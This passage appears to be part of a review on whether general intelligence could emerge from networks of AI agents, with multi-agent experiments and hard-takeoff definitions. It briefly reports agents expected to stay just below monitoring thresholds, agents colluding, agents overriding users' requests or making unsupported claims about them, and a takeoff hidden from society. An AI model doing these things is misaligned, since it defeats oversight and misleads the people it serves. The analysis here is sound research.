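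| *AGIs as collectives* | Yes, and much alike | Only in part, since cooperation grows out of the members' incentives | Not in the basic picture |
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes | Either way | Not necessarily, though mixed groups are possible |
| Evans and colleagues | The people are, and the agents are socially intelligent | In part, through institutions that people build for agents | Yes, always |

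General intelligence emerges from the group only in the proposals with "no" in the first column. The others start with general intelligence and use the group to add to it.

### Copies and shared gaps

Pooling agents helps only if they lack different abilities, and many agents run on the same few models. Genewein and colleagues call specialisation in today's AI collectives "often superficial". The specialists are usually one generalist model given different instructions, or several generalists dividing up a job, and most of the gain in efficiency comes from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a collective of near-identical language models can achieve the synergies that diverse human groups can. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that the agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but copies are also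 less likely to have complementary skills.

Agents may also have the same weaknesses. According to Genewein and colleagues, current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning. If no agent can retain what it learns from experience, a network can't solve the problem by finding one that can.

Division of labour still gets around some shared limits. An agent that can take in only a few books at a time can't read an entire archive, but a thousand such agents can each read a part and pass on what they find. Copies also don't have to stay alike. A developer could give one copy the equivalent of many careers' experience in a single field, then run many copies of it. The patchwork argument depends on far more real specialisation of this kind than exists now.

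### General models and the price of specialists

Drexler's case for specialist systems began with how people learn. Chemists, accountants and engineers can train at the same time because their fields overlap little, and he thought the same would hold for machines. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise over all human knowledge. When he wrote, separate networks recognised faces, translated sentences and played Go. Since then, developers have trained single models on much of what people have written, and those models translate, write programs and interpret pictures. General models may keep taking over work from specialist ones until a single general model can do everything.

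Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument that specialists should keep an advantage over a single model. They observe that no single model leads on every benchmark, and they divide the world's tasks into K separate kinds. Describing an input in full takes D numbers, but inputs of any one kind vary in far fewer ways, at most d. With N training examples, a single model's error is proportional to N^(−1/D). If a router sends each input to the right specialist, the combined error is proportional to K × N^(−1/d).

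Suppose there are a million examples and ten kinds of task, with D = 12 and d = 3. Leaving out constants, the single model's error is about 0.32 and the specialists' is 0.10. With a hundred kinds of task and the same data, the specialists' error rises to 1 and the single model does better. If the data then grows to a trillion examples, the specialists' error falls to 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the single model.

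The result depends mostly on its assumptions. Liao and colleagues assume that tasks divide cleanly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. They also assume that the single model has to learn across all D dimensions, although real networks can discover that inputs fall into simpler kinds. Drexler himself described a translation network whose sub-networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning those roles.

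Liao and colleagues also derive a penalty for using a single model, because its settings are a compromise between what is best for each task. The penalty disappears if the same settings are best for every task, which is more plausible in a very large network. Their comparison also leaves out what the single model learns about one task from practice at another. The result is important if most human tasks are separate, but the success of general models suggests that many of them overlap.

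Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best models cost too much for most jobs, and that a specialist may still be slightly cheaper even if those models become inexpensive. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If a job costs ten cents with a general model and one cent with a specialist, the specialist saves nine cents. If both prices fall fourfold a year, after two years it saves only about half a cent. Using the specialist is then worthwhile only if finding it, explaining the job and checking the result cost less than that. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should build AI systems from deliberately limited agents, accept that such overheads may outweigh the savings.

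A saving of about half a cent per job still comes to over five million dollars for a company with a billion such jobs, so specialists could well stay in use. But this would only show that a network of many kinds of agent will exist. Laboratories would still build general models, and customers would still pay for them when no specialist could do the job. The premise about cost therefore gives little reason to expect the network to become general first.

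### The agent that does the hiring

A protocol lets an agent send a request to a specialist, but the agent has to recognize when it needs one. In most current designs, an orchestrator like Agent A does this. Hyland and colleagues warn that if the orchestrator has to be fully general, with access to all information and tools, the designers have only moved the single powerful system up a level. This would defeat the patchwork hypothesis, because the network would then include a member that is already fully general.

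Tomašev and colleagues think an ordinary network could suddenly become a patchwork AGI, for instance if somebody introduced a smarter orchestrator that was better at dividing up tasks. But in that case, most of the general intelligence would probably have come from the new orchestrator.

Hyland and colleagues propose using several orchestrators, each with a narrow mandate, that check one another. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest doing without a central orchestrator, since agents could use a market to buy the skills they lack. No agent would then need to know everything, but the buyer would still have to describe what it wants and recognise whether it got it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that automatic contracts can't judge the quality of complex work, and suggest using AI judges. This should work well where checking is much easier than doing, as with a mathematical proof that a computer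 can verify. It is harder to see how it would work for a business strategy, where a good judge needs to know nearly as much as a good strategist.

The members might also develop incompatible goals. Gharbawi considers this worry in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff that makes a similar case for general intelligence from narrow agents. He replies that human societies have the same problem and manage it through shared norms and institutions. But people, unlike narrow agents, are generally intelligent, so they can apply a norm to a case that nobody foresaw. Neurons, another of his examples, are a better comparison because no neuron is intelligent. However, evolution adjusted neurons to one another over hundreds of millions of years. Competition between companies adjusts AI agents to one another in a similar way, but it selects for profit and has had only a few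 years.

### Whether a collection of specialists would count

Some researchers would deny that a network was intelligent even if it could do every task. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) answers an objection of this kind from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. They hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use the inverse square law for both gravity and electric force. On their view, "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" have many capabilities but no intelligence.

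Kilov replies that this standard would rule out most human thinking. He cites a 1980 experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. When nobody told them the story was relevant, 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story, and everyone found the solution.

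Experts are often no more flexible than other people. Radiologists were no better than others at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices with a tax law that replaced one they knew. Kilov concludes that human expertise is a collection of separate skills. He argues that if this counts as general intelligence in people, it should also count in a machine with millions of specialised modules.

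Since AGI is an ability to do tasks, Kilov's conclusion holds regardless of human psychology. But his examples are mostly about how badly skills transfer, and people are general largely because they can learn new skills. The accountants, for example, presumably learned the new law eventually. An archipelago with a fixed set of islands could not learn new skills. It would need something like Drexler's service for developing new services, which is the part that already looks most like general intelligence.

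### People inside the network

A network that includes people can do whatever those people can, so including them could make the claim trivial. Tomašev and colleagues accept this. They would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire humans only for narrow expert questions or physical work. But they also describe a mature agent economy in which "the primary human role is orchestration and verification", and if people do the orchestrating, the economy doesn't meet even the weaker definition.

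Answering a narrow question can also require a lot of general intelligence. A person can answer "Is this contract fair?" in one word, but only with a good understanding of business and people.

The obvious way to test whether a network of AI systems is general by itself is to remove the people. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as a system that does no better with a large group of humans than without them, though they settled on a different definition. The same comparison could work at a lower level of intelligence. A tester would give the network a broad sample of cognitive tasks, let it consult people on half of them, and compare the results. If the network did about as well without people, people would not be the source of its generality. Evans and colleagues would presumably see little point in this test, because they expect people to remain part of the system.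 Their prediction is therefore about a society of people and machines, and it could come true even if no network of machines ever became general by itself.

### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A laboratory that trains a single general model can test it before release, but general intelligence in a network may have no clear moment of arrival. Gharbawi warns that benchmarks for individual agents could miss it, since every agent in the network would still fail them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. This would be the main sign. To detect it early, they would track the hardest tasks that the best groups can do and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters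 with heavy traffic, which they call "intelligence cores".

Traffic is the easiest of these to measure for anyone who has the records. Software could already find clusters of agents that constantly exchange data within one company's platform. But the programs in a payroll system also do this, so finding a cluster only narrows the search. Agents are also harder to track than people because their owners can delete, copy and restart them, and because agents can create helpers. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent register an identity tied to a legal owner and log its actions in a tamper-proof record. The open internet has no such system, and they worry most about a network that forms there without a plan.

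Measuring what groups can do that their members can't is much harder. A thousand agents can form more than 41 billion groups of four, so nobody can test them all. A tester also has to decide what counts as working alone. Agent D fails at the financial report without a search tool but might succeed with one. Each member therefore needs the group's tools as well as an equal computing budget. Otherwise, abilities would seem "emergent" wherever somebody had restricted an agent's permissions. There is also no agreed way to count "new kinds of ability".

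Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend that monitors keep some of their measures secret and change them. They also suggest watching trends, because general intelligence could arrive gradually. Watching trends can show that a network is becoming more capable, but someone still has to decide what level of capability counts as general.

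A more practical check might be to test the network as if it were one system. Many assistants can already call on other agents, so a tester could use any one of them to give the network a broad set of unseen tasks, with a fixed budget and no human help. The tester could then give the same tasks to each of the strongest members working alone, with the same budget and tools. This test would miss groups that the chosen assistant can't reach, and its result might soon be out of date because agents constantly join and leave an open network.

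## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Researchers rarely compare a team of agents with a single agent that has the same tools and computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most comprehensive comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

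The teams differed in which agents could communicate with each other. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that divided up the task and checked the results. Agents in a decentralised team debated for several rounds to reach a consensus. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

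| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team, relative to it | Worst kind of team, relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | A junior financial analyst's work | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
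| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In absolute terms, the largest gain was from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%, and the largest loss was from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

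Judging by the agents' logs, the results vary so much because some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. On a financial question, one agent can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations. A single agent followed one lead after another and covered too little of the question. PlanCraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting to three different agents. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

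### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations. The main finding was that extra agents help when a single agent does poorly and do harm when it does well. Two of the fitted coefficients determine where the effect changes from help to harm. When all quantities are measured in standard deviations from their average, having more agents contributes 0.040 by itself, and this contribution falls by 0.236 for every standard deviation by which the single agent's score is above average. The two effects cancel at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which is a score of about 45%. The pattern makes sense because an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks has at most 20 points left to gain, and the team still has to use some of its resources on messages.

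The exact figure is much less certain than the pattern. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. Across that interval, the crossing point ranges from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it. WorkBench is also an awkward case, because the best kind of team did better than the single agent there even though the single agent scored 63%.

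The full model, which has 20 parameters, explains only 37.3% of the variance in scores on combinations it was not fitted to. A model that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate add little to the prediction of scores. The full model is more useful for choosing between designs. It picked the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

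The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. In the statistical model, error amplification has no significant direct effect on scores (p = 0.658).

Kim and colleagues published the study in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They report that the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation cases, and they call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. They also report that a related error term, which takes the single agent's score into account, passes a stricter statistical test.

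### A test on newer models

The models in that study are now more than a year old. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on six small or mid-sized models, some of them newer, and published their plan before they began. They point out that the original 94% figure means 15 of 16 cases, each with only 20 tasks and so a margin of error of about 20 points. They also point out that the interaction behind the 45% figure is not significant under the stricter statistical test.

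Yang and Shi used a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, following a written policy. Success depends mainly on whether the company's database, or the customer's phone, is in the right state at the end. The single agent did everything itself. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted the policy. The researchers set a text allowance based on how much the single agent used, and the team could write up to four times that allowance.

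The single agent beat the team in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. It succeeded in 1,362 of 1,950 conversations, and the team succeeded in 768 of 1,950. In the main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. The team ran out of budget in 666 of its failures. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no budget limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these two combinations but wrote 5.5 times as much.

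The team was seriously handicapped, however, because its orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools. When ordered to change a record, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. On three combinations, they also tested a single agent that followed a similar routine of planning and reviewing under the same budget as the team. In one of these, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The extra routine therefore did no harm, and the damage came from dividing the work or hiding the tools.

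Customer service is also unusually hard to divide. Customers supply information a piece at a time and change their minds, so nobody can split up the task in advance. This could explain why the 45% rule failed here. A low score means there is room to improve, but a team can improve on it only if the task can be divided.

Other comparisons with equal budgets also mostly favour single agents. Yang and Shi report that Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same thinking budget, and that the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. In theory, a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read is at least as efficient as any team, because dividing the work can lose information but can't add any. Real models don't make perfect use of what they read, so teams may sometimes do better.

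### Agents as colleagues

Much of a team's performance depends on how its members treat each other. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments on swarms of its Claude agents, the agents worked together efficiently when one could use another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggled when they had to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

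The computer scientist Diyi Yang, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, reported that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. She considers social intelligence, rather than programming skill, the main bottleneck.

More capable models don't reliably cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other and are all instructed to help. Their interests don't conflict, so any failure is a failure to cooperate. Among the eight language models tested, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Explicit protocols and small rewards for helping improved the results.

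When agents work for different people, each has a reason to put its own user first. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and others overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. With a shared budget, naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped. For the food order, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did.

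These repairs are all forms of organisation that somebody added from outside. Current agents often fail to read, help or wait unless something makes them, though the results don't suggest that they can't cooperate. Agents with separate tasks have also coordinated without being asked, and Anthropic lists collusion among its findings, so agents may not act separately even when nobody has designed them to coordinate.

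### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, has almost no such organisation. Li and colleagues posted tasks there from accounts that looked and read like those of ordinary agents, and did not intervene in the discussion that followed. The hardest tasks were reasoning problems, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Intermediate tasks required agents to combine information from several contributors. In the easiest tasks, agents only had to continue a count. Each level was a precondition for the one above, so failure on the easiest tasks could explain failure on the hardest.

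On the hard problems, the group was right far less often than a strong model working alone, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant. Most posts with scattered information got no response, but when agents did respond, they often combined the information correctly. Even the counting tasks mostly got no reply, and many of the replies they did get ignored what previous agents had written. Across the platform, discussions rarely went beyond a single reply.

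Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, which seems right. But an agent on a forum has little reason to answer a stranger's exam question, and may never see it among millions of posts. The middle level is the most informative, because it suggests that many agents could have worked together but didn't. The test is therefore better evidence of how rarely these agents engage with each other than of how well a group would reason if its members did.

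Lu and colleagues studied the forum's public record from January to March 2026, which contained 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments. They found that 93.5% of posts had no replies. If all the comments were on the remaining 6.5%, those posts averaged about 20 comments each.

Lu and colleagues argue that the way agents connect, rather than their intelligence, holds back collective behaviour. In a typical group discussion, a few very active agents post and the others comment without responding to one another, so a thread with ten participants may work more like a broadcast than a discussion. They call this "topological collapse", after topology, the mathematics of how things connect. On their scale of how equally members of a group take part, from 0 to 1, Moltbook scored 0.41, and face-to-face contacts among 403 people at a conference scored 0.69.

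Their evidence for this cause comes from experiments on how norms spread, and none of it measures whether a group can solve a problem. In 1,040 simulations, simple programmed agents played a game about contributing to a common fund, and some started with a norm that the others could adopt. When agents met in pairs, a norm that 5% held at the start spread to about 91%. When they met in threes and followed the majority, it fell below 2%. But when 15% held the norm at the start, it spread to 97% even in threes.

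Majority rule largely explains the contrast. If 5% of agents hold a norm and groups of three form at random, only about 0.7% of groups contain the two holders needed for a majority. In the simulations, pairs also spread a rare norm better than groups do, which fits poorly with the idea that collective behaviour needs groups. Easy spread doesn't always help solve problems, because mistakes can spread as easily as correct answers.

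Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents built on 22 language models. The equality score barely differed between models, but it had little room to differ because the researchers had fixed who talked to whom. Under identical conditions, however, the norm spread to almost no agents built on GLM-5 and to almost all of those built on GPT-5.4. The connections between agents may limit what a group can do, but these results suggest that the choice of model also matters a great deal.

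Many Moltbook accounts may not be independent agents. About two thirds (66.1%) showed at least one of four signs of being coordinated puppets, such as duplicated text or synchronised posting. Without these accounts, the average discussion shrank from about ten participants to between five and six. Activity remained very unequal, so these accounts don't fully explain the inequality, but they make Moltbook a poor sample of how independent agents behave.

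### Debate inside one model

By contrast, when a single model argues with itself, every voice has access to everything the others have written. Evans and colleagues attribute the success of reasoning models to such debates, but it is hard to show that the debate is a cause. Harder problems might lead a model both to debate more and to think for longer, and the extra thinking alone might explain the success.

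In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026), J. Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, prompted models towards conversation between several parties and amplified it, instead of only observing when it occurred. From the effect on accuracy, Evans and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself, rather than longer thinking alone, explains the models' advantage on hard problems.

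This is much better evidence than a correlation, but starting a conversation can change several things at once. A second voice usually checks the first one's work and often suggests another approach, and a model could do both without a conversation. The benefit also may not carry over to teams of separate agents. The teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues studied had to compress what they knew into messages, which a model debating with itself mostly avoids.

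### A thousand programmers without a manager

Large teams have done much better on large programming tasks. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested whether teams of agents could rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without the internet. The tasks were the five hardest of the 200 in a benchmark, and included the video software FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc. The original programs ranged from about 100,000 to 2.8 million lines of code. All the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol.

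A single agent's programs passed 19.3% of the tests on average. Eight agents reached 20.7%, 32 reached 26.5% and 128 reached 28.8%. On pandoc alone, the figure rose from 33.9% for one agent to 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024. The large teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, which the single agent had not managed after two hours.

Every agent received the same instructions apart from its number, and no orchestrator assigned the work. Each agent repeatedly read what the others had done, announced which part of the job it would take, did the work, tested it, and merged the result into a shared copy of the program. A version-control system recorded every change and flagged conflicting edits. Agents could also send messages and search a common record of findings and failed attempts.

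Within these rules, the agents developed a division of labour that nobody had assigned. In teams of 128, they began to choose reviewers for their experience and to reuse procedures that had worked. Among 1,024 agents, several took on the job of combining other agents' work. An agent with finished code might contact a few of these integrators, give the code to the first to respond and cancel the other requests. This is probably the clearest case so far of useful organisation emerging among AI agents, though the designers supplied the common goal, the work cycle and all the means of communication.

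The comparison gave every team six hours but did not equalize total computation. A team of 128 agents could use up to 128 times as much computation as the single agent, and it scored about one and a half times as high. On pandoc, increasing the team from 128 agents to 1,024 raised the score by only four percentage points. Zhan and colleagues recommend their method for people with a strict time limit, and the comparison is fair for that purpose.

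Coordination takes up a larger share of the effort as teams grow. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which also measured organisations of agents at different sizes, reports that code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of public messages grew faster.

### Two very long proofs

The most impressive results from teams of agents are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows. Formalising a theorem means writing a proof that the kernel accepts, including every detail a human reader would normally fill in.

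In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote the formalisation with the help of a system called Prove2Me. For a second formal proof, Martin and colleagues used 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, with general-purpose tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof in 30 hours.

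One agent would need about three and a half years to do as much work as 1,000 agents working for 30 hours, so it is close to impossible in practice to compare the team with a single agent given equal computation. Whatever that comparison would show, the team is faster.

Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube. Every finite group breaks down into "simple" groups, as a molecule does into atoms, and the classification is the theorem that lists all the finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result was about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or 1.8 million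 lines a day, far more than any person could read.

The checker makes such speed useful. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and agents get each one right 99.9% of the time. Without a check, the chance that the whole proof is correct is about 0.005%. The checker catches each wrong step, so the agent can try again. Even an agent that succeeds in only half its attempts will fail ten times in a row less than 0.1% of the time. The five-step financial report in the earlier example had no such check.

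Lean also makes the work easier to divide. Once an intermediate result is stated exactly, one agent can work on proving it while the others assume it and build on it, without needing to know how the proof will go. The agents interact almost entirely through a clear request and a clear result, and Anthropic found that agents work well together this way.

If a definition is wrong, Lean's kernel may accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean code is an important signal, but that people should run some tests first when an AI has written it. Those tests take far less time than reading 43 million lines.

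People also provided the plan. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton and colleagues name 31 human contributors and publish the blueprint that the agents received at the start, which has 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The blueprint built on the work of mathematicians who had already found the proof and divided it into parts. The agents did more than copy that work, however. The project uncovered a problem in a published argument for one of the major theorems, and the formal proof uses a different argument to avoid it.

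Human direction can be just as important in research on open questions, where agents have no finished proof to follow. *Avalon-M1* describes one large run in which researchers chose which version of a problem each group of agents received, moved agents between problems, and passed insights from group to group. Nobody tried a single agent on the same problems, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the group and how much from the people directing it.

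### Why some teams succeed

Neither the agents on Moltbook nor the programmers in Agensh had a manager, so the lack of one doesn't explain why Moltbook failed. The important difference seems to be that each Agensh worker had to read the others' progress before choosing a task, and that all of them were building the same program. Agents on Moltbook could ignore each other without consequences. Division of labour emerged spontaneously only among agents that already had a common goal and a reason to pay attention to each other.

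A common goal isn't enough if the task can't be divided into parts. The PlanCraft teams shared a goal but did much worse than single agents because each step depended on the last. Financial research, large programs and long proofs all contain many parts that agents can work on at the same time. They are also too large for one agent to do much of in the time available, so the benefit of adding agents is more likely to outweigh the overhead of coordination. A task's size and divisibility may be a better guide to when teams will help than the 45% rule, although a low score and a large task often go together.

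The successes are better evidence for the value of organisation than for the emergence claim. The strongest ones used very capable general models to work on software and mathematics, and people supplied the goal and the means of coordination. A patchwork AGI would have to divide up unfamiliar tasks by itself, including many that are hard to check, such as devising a business strategy, which can't be tested within minutes. Software is easier to check. In one Agensh run, several agents approved a change to the team's version of the programming language PHP before another agent found a case in which it failed. They withdrew their approval and the author fixed the problem, because anyone could run the program and see the failure.

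## What a hard takeoff means

Good and Yudkowsky both expected self-improving machines to surpass people quickly, but writers now use "hard takeoff" for several different predictions. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from 2025, describes the version people commonly discussed one or two decades ago. In it, a small team builds an unimpressive AI that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little hardware. This version makes claims about speed (days to months), place (a single small project) and cause (self-improvement). It also implies something about shape, meaning how the rate of progress changes.

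Any of these four can vary without the others. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, acknowledged that the usual positions combine several dimensions that might be independent. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* points out that how soon a takeoff begins is also a separate matter. It could start next year and last for decades, or start in 2100 and be over in a week.

### How fast is fast?

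The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known time spans for a takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes them: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The wiki article *AI Takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as hard, so a six-month takeoff is hard by the wiki's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

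Yudkowsky's estimate comes from his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He thought an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. A century is only about 5,000 times as long as a week, whereas the age of the universe is about 10⁶¹ times the shortest time with any known physical meaning. The range between a week and a century is narrow by comparison, and he saw no reason for an AI's takeoff to fall within it just because people live at that pace. He compared people who expect a human-paced takeoff to a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not.

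Yudkowsky called this a fairly naive version of the argument. It works only if nothing ties the AI to human timescales. One commenter on his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* replied that the AI would be tied to them in many ways, because people would do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and it would then depend for a time on the human economy to build its parts. The commenter seems right about current AI, since chip factories take years to build.

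Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years rather than a week. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. If a hard takeoff is one that is too fast for society to react to, its speed should be measured from when people notice it, so a fairly slow takeoff can still be hard if it is kept secret.

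The length also depends on where one starts counting. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about researcher Tom Davidson's model, reports his prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. This takeoff lasts about four years if counted from the 20% point, but a year or less if counted from human level.

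### The shape of the curve

With steady growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. With exponential growth, it keeps doubling in the same length of time. With hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting with 12 months, then 6, then 3, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues explain that "singularity" literally means this infinite growth in a finite time. They add that in real systems, frictions usually slow the growth long before that point and bend the curve into an S.

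Growth of any of these shapes can be fast or slow. An example from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper shows this, although he used it for another purpose. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because atoms release a small share of neutrons after a delay. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. Both curves are exponential, but one is 1,200 times faster than the other.

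AI progress can be smooth and still very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. Evidence that AI improves without jumps is therefore weak evidence that people will have time to react.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that shape and speed are linked once an AI improves itself. Either each improvement leads to too few further ones and the process peters out, or it explodes. A gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". A commenter correctly objected that the post's compound interest equation has no such keyhole, because the interest rate can take any value. Yudkowsky's claim needs growth to be very sensitive to how quickly improvements become harder to find,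 which is the subject of the growth equation in the next section.

### A definition by economic output

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that doesn't require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise it is fast.

This definition is mostly about warning rather than speed, since it depends on whether a period of unusual growth comes before a period of extraordinary growth. AI Impacts applied the same ratio to history, looking for times when the economy doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable earlier one that seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture. The clear case was a fast takeoff by Christiano's ratio, even though it took a thousand years,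 which is very slow by Bostrom's time spans.

AI could produce a similar mismatch. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online post, argues that AI might improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. For example, suppose that people produce 100 units a year, that AI output simply adds to theirs, and that AI output quadruples every year:

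| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 103.1 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 300 |

Total output doubles in the fifth year, after growing by only half in the previous four. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although AI output has grown at the same rate throughout and anyone who tracked it could have seen the doubling coming. If AI output tripled each year instead, total output would grow from about 101 to 200 in the four years before its first one-year doubling. With ordinary growth in human output added, it would more than double in those four years, so the takeoff would be slow.

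In what appears to be his own reply to the post, Christiano used the tripling case and raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%. He put almost all of this probability on scenarios close to the boundary, and gave much more abrupt ones less than 10%. He also expected people and AI to be more productive together than apart, which would make AI useful earlier and the takeoff slower.

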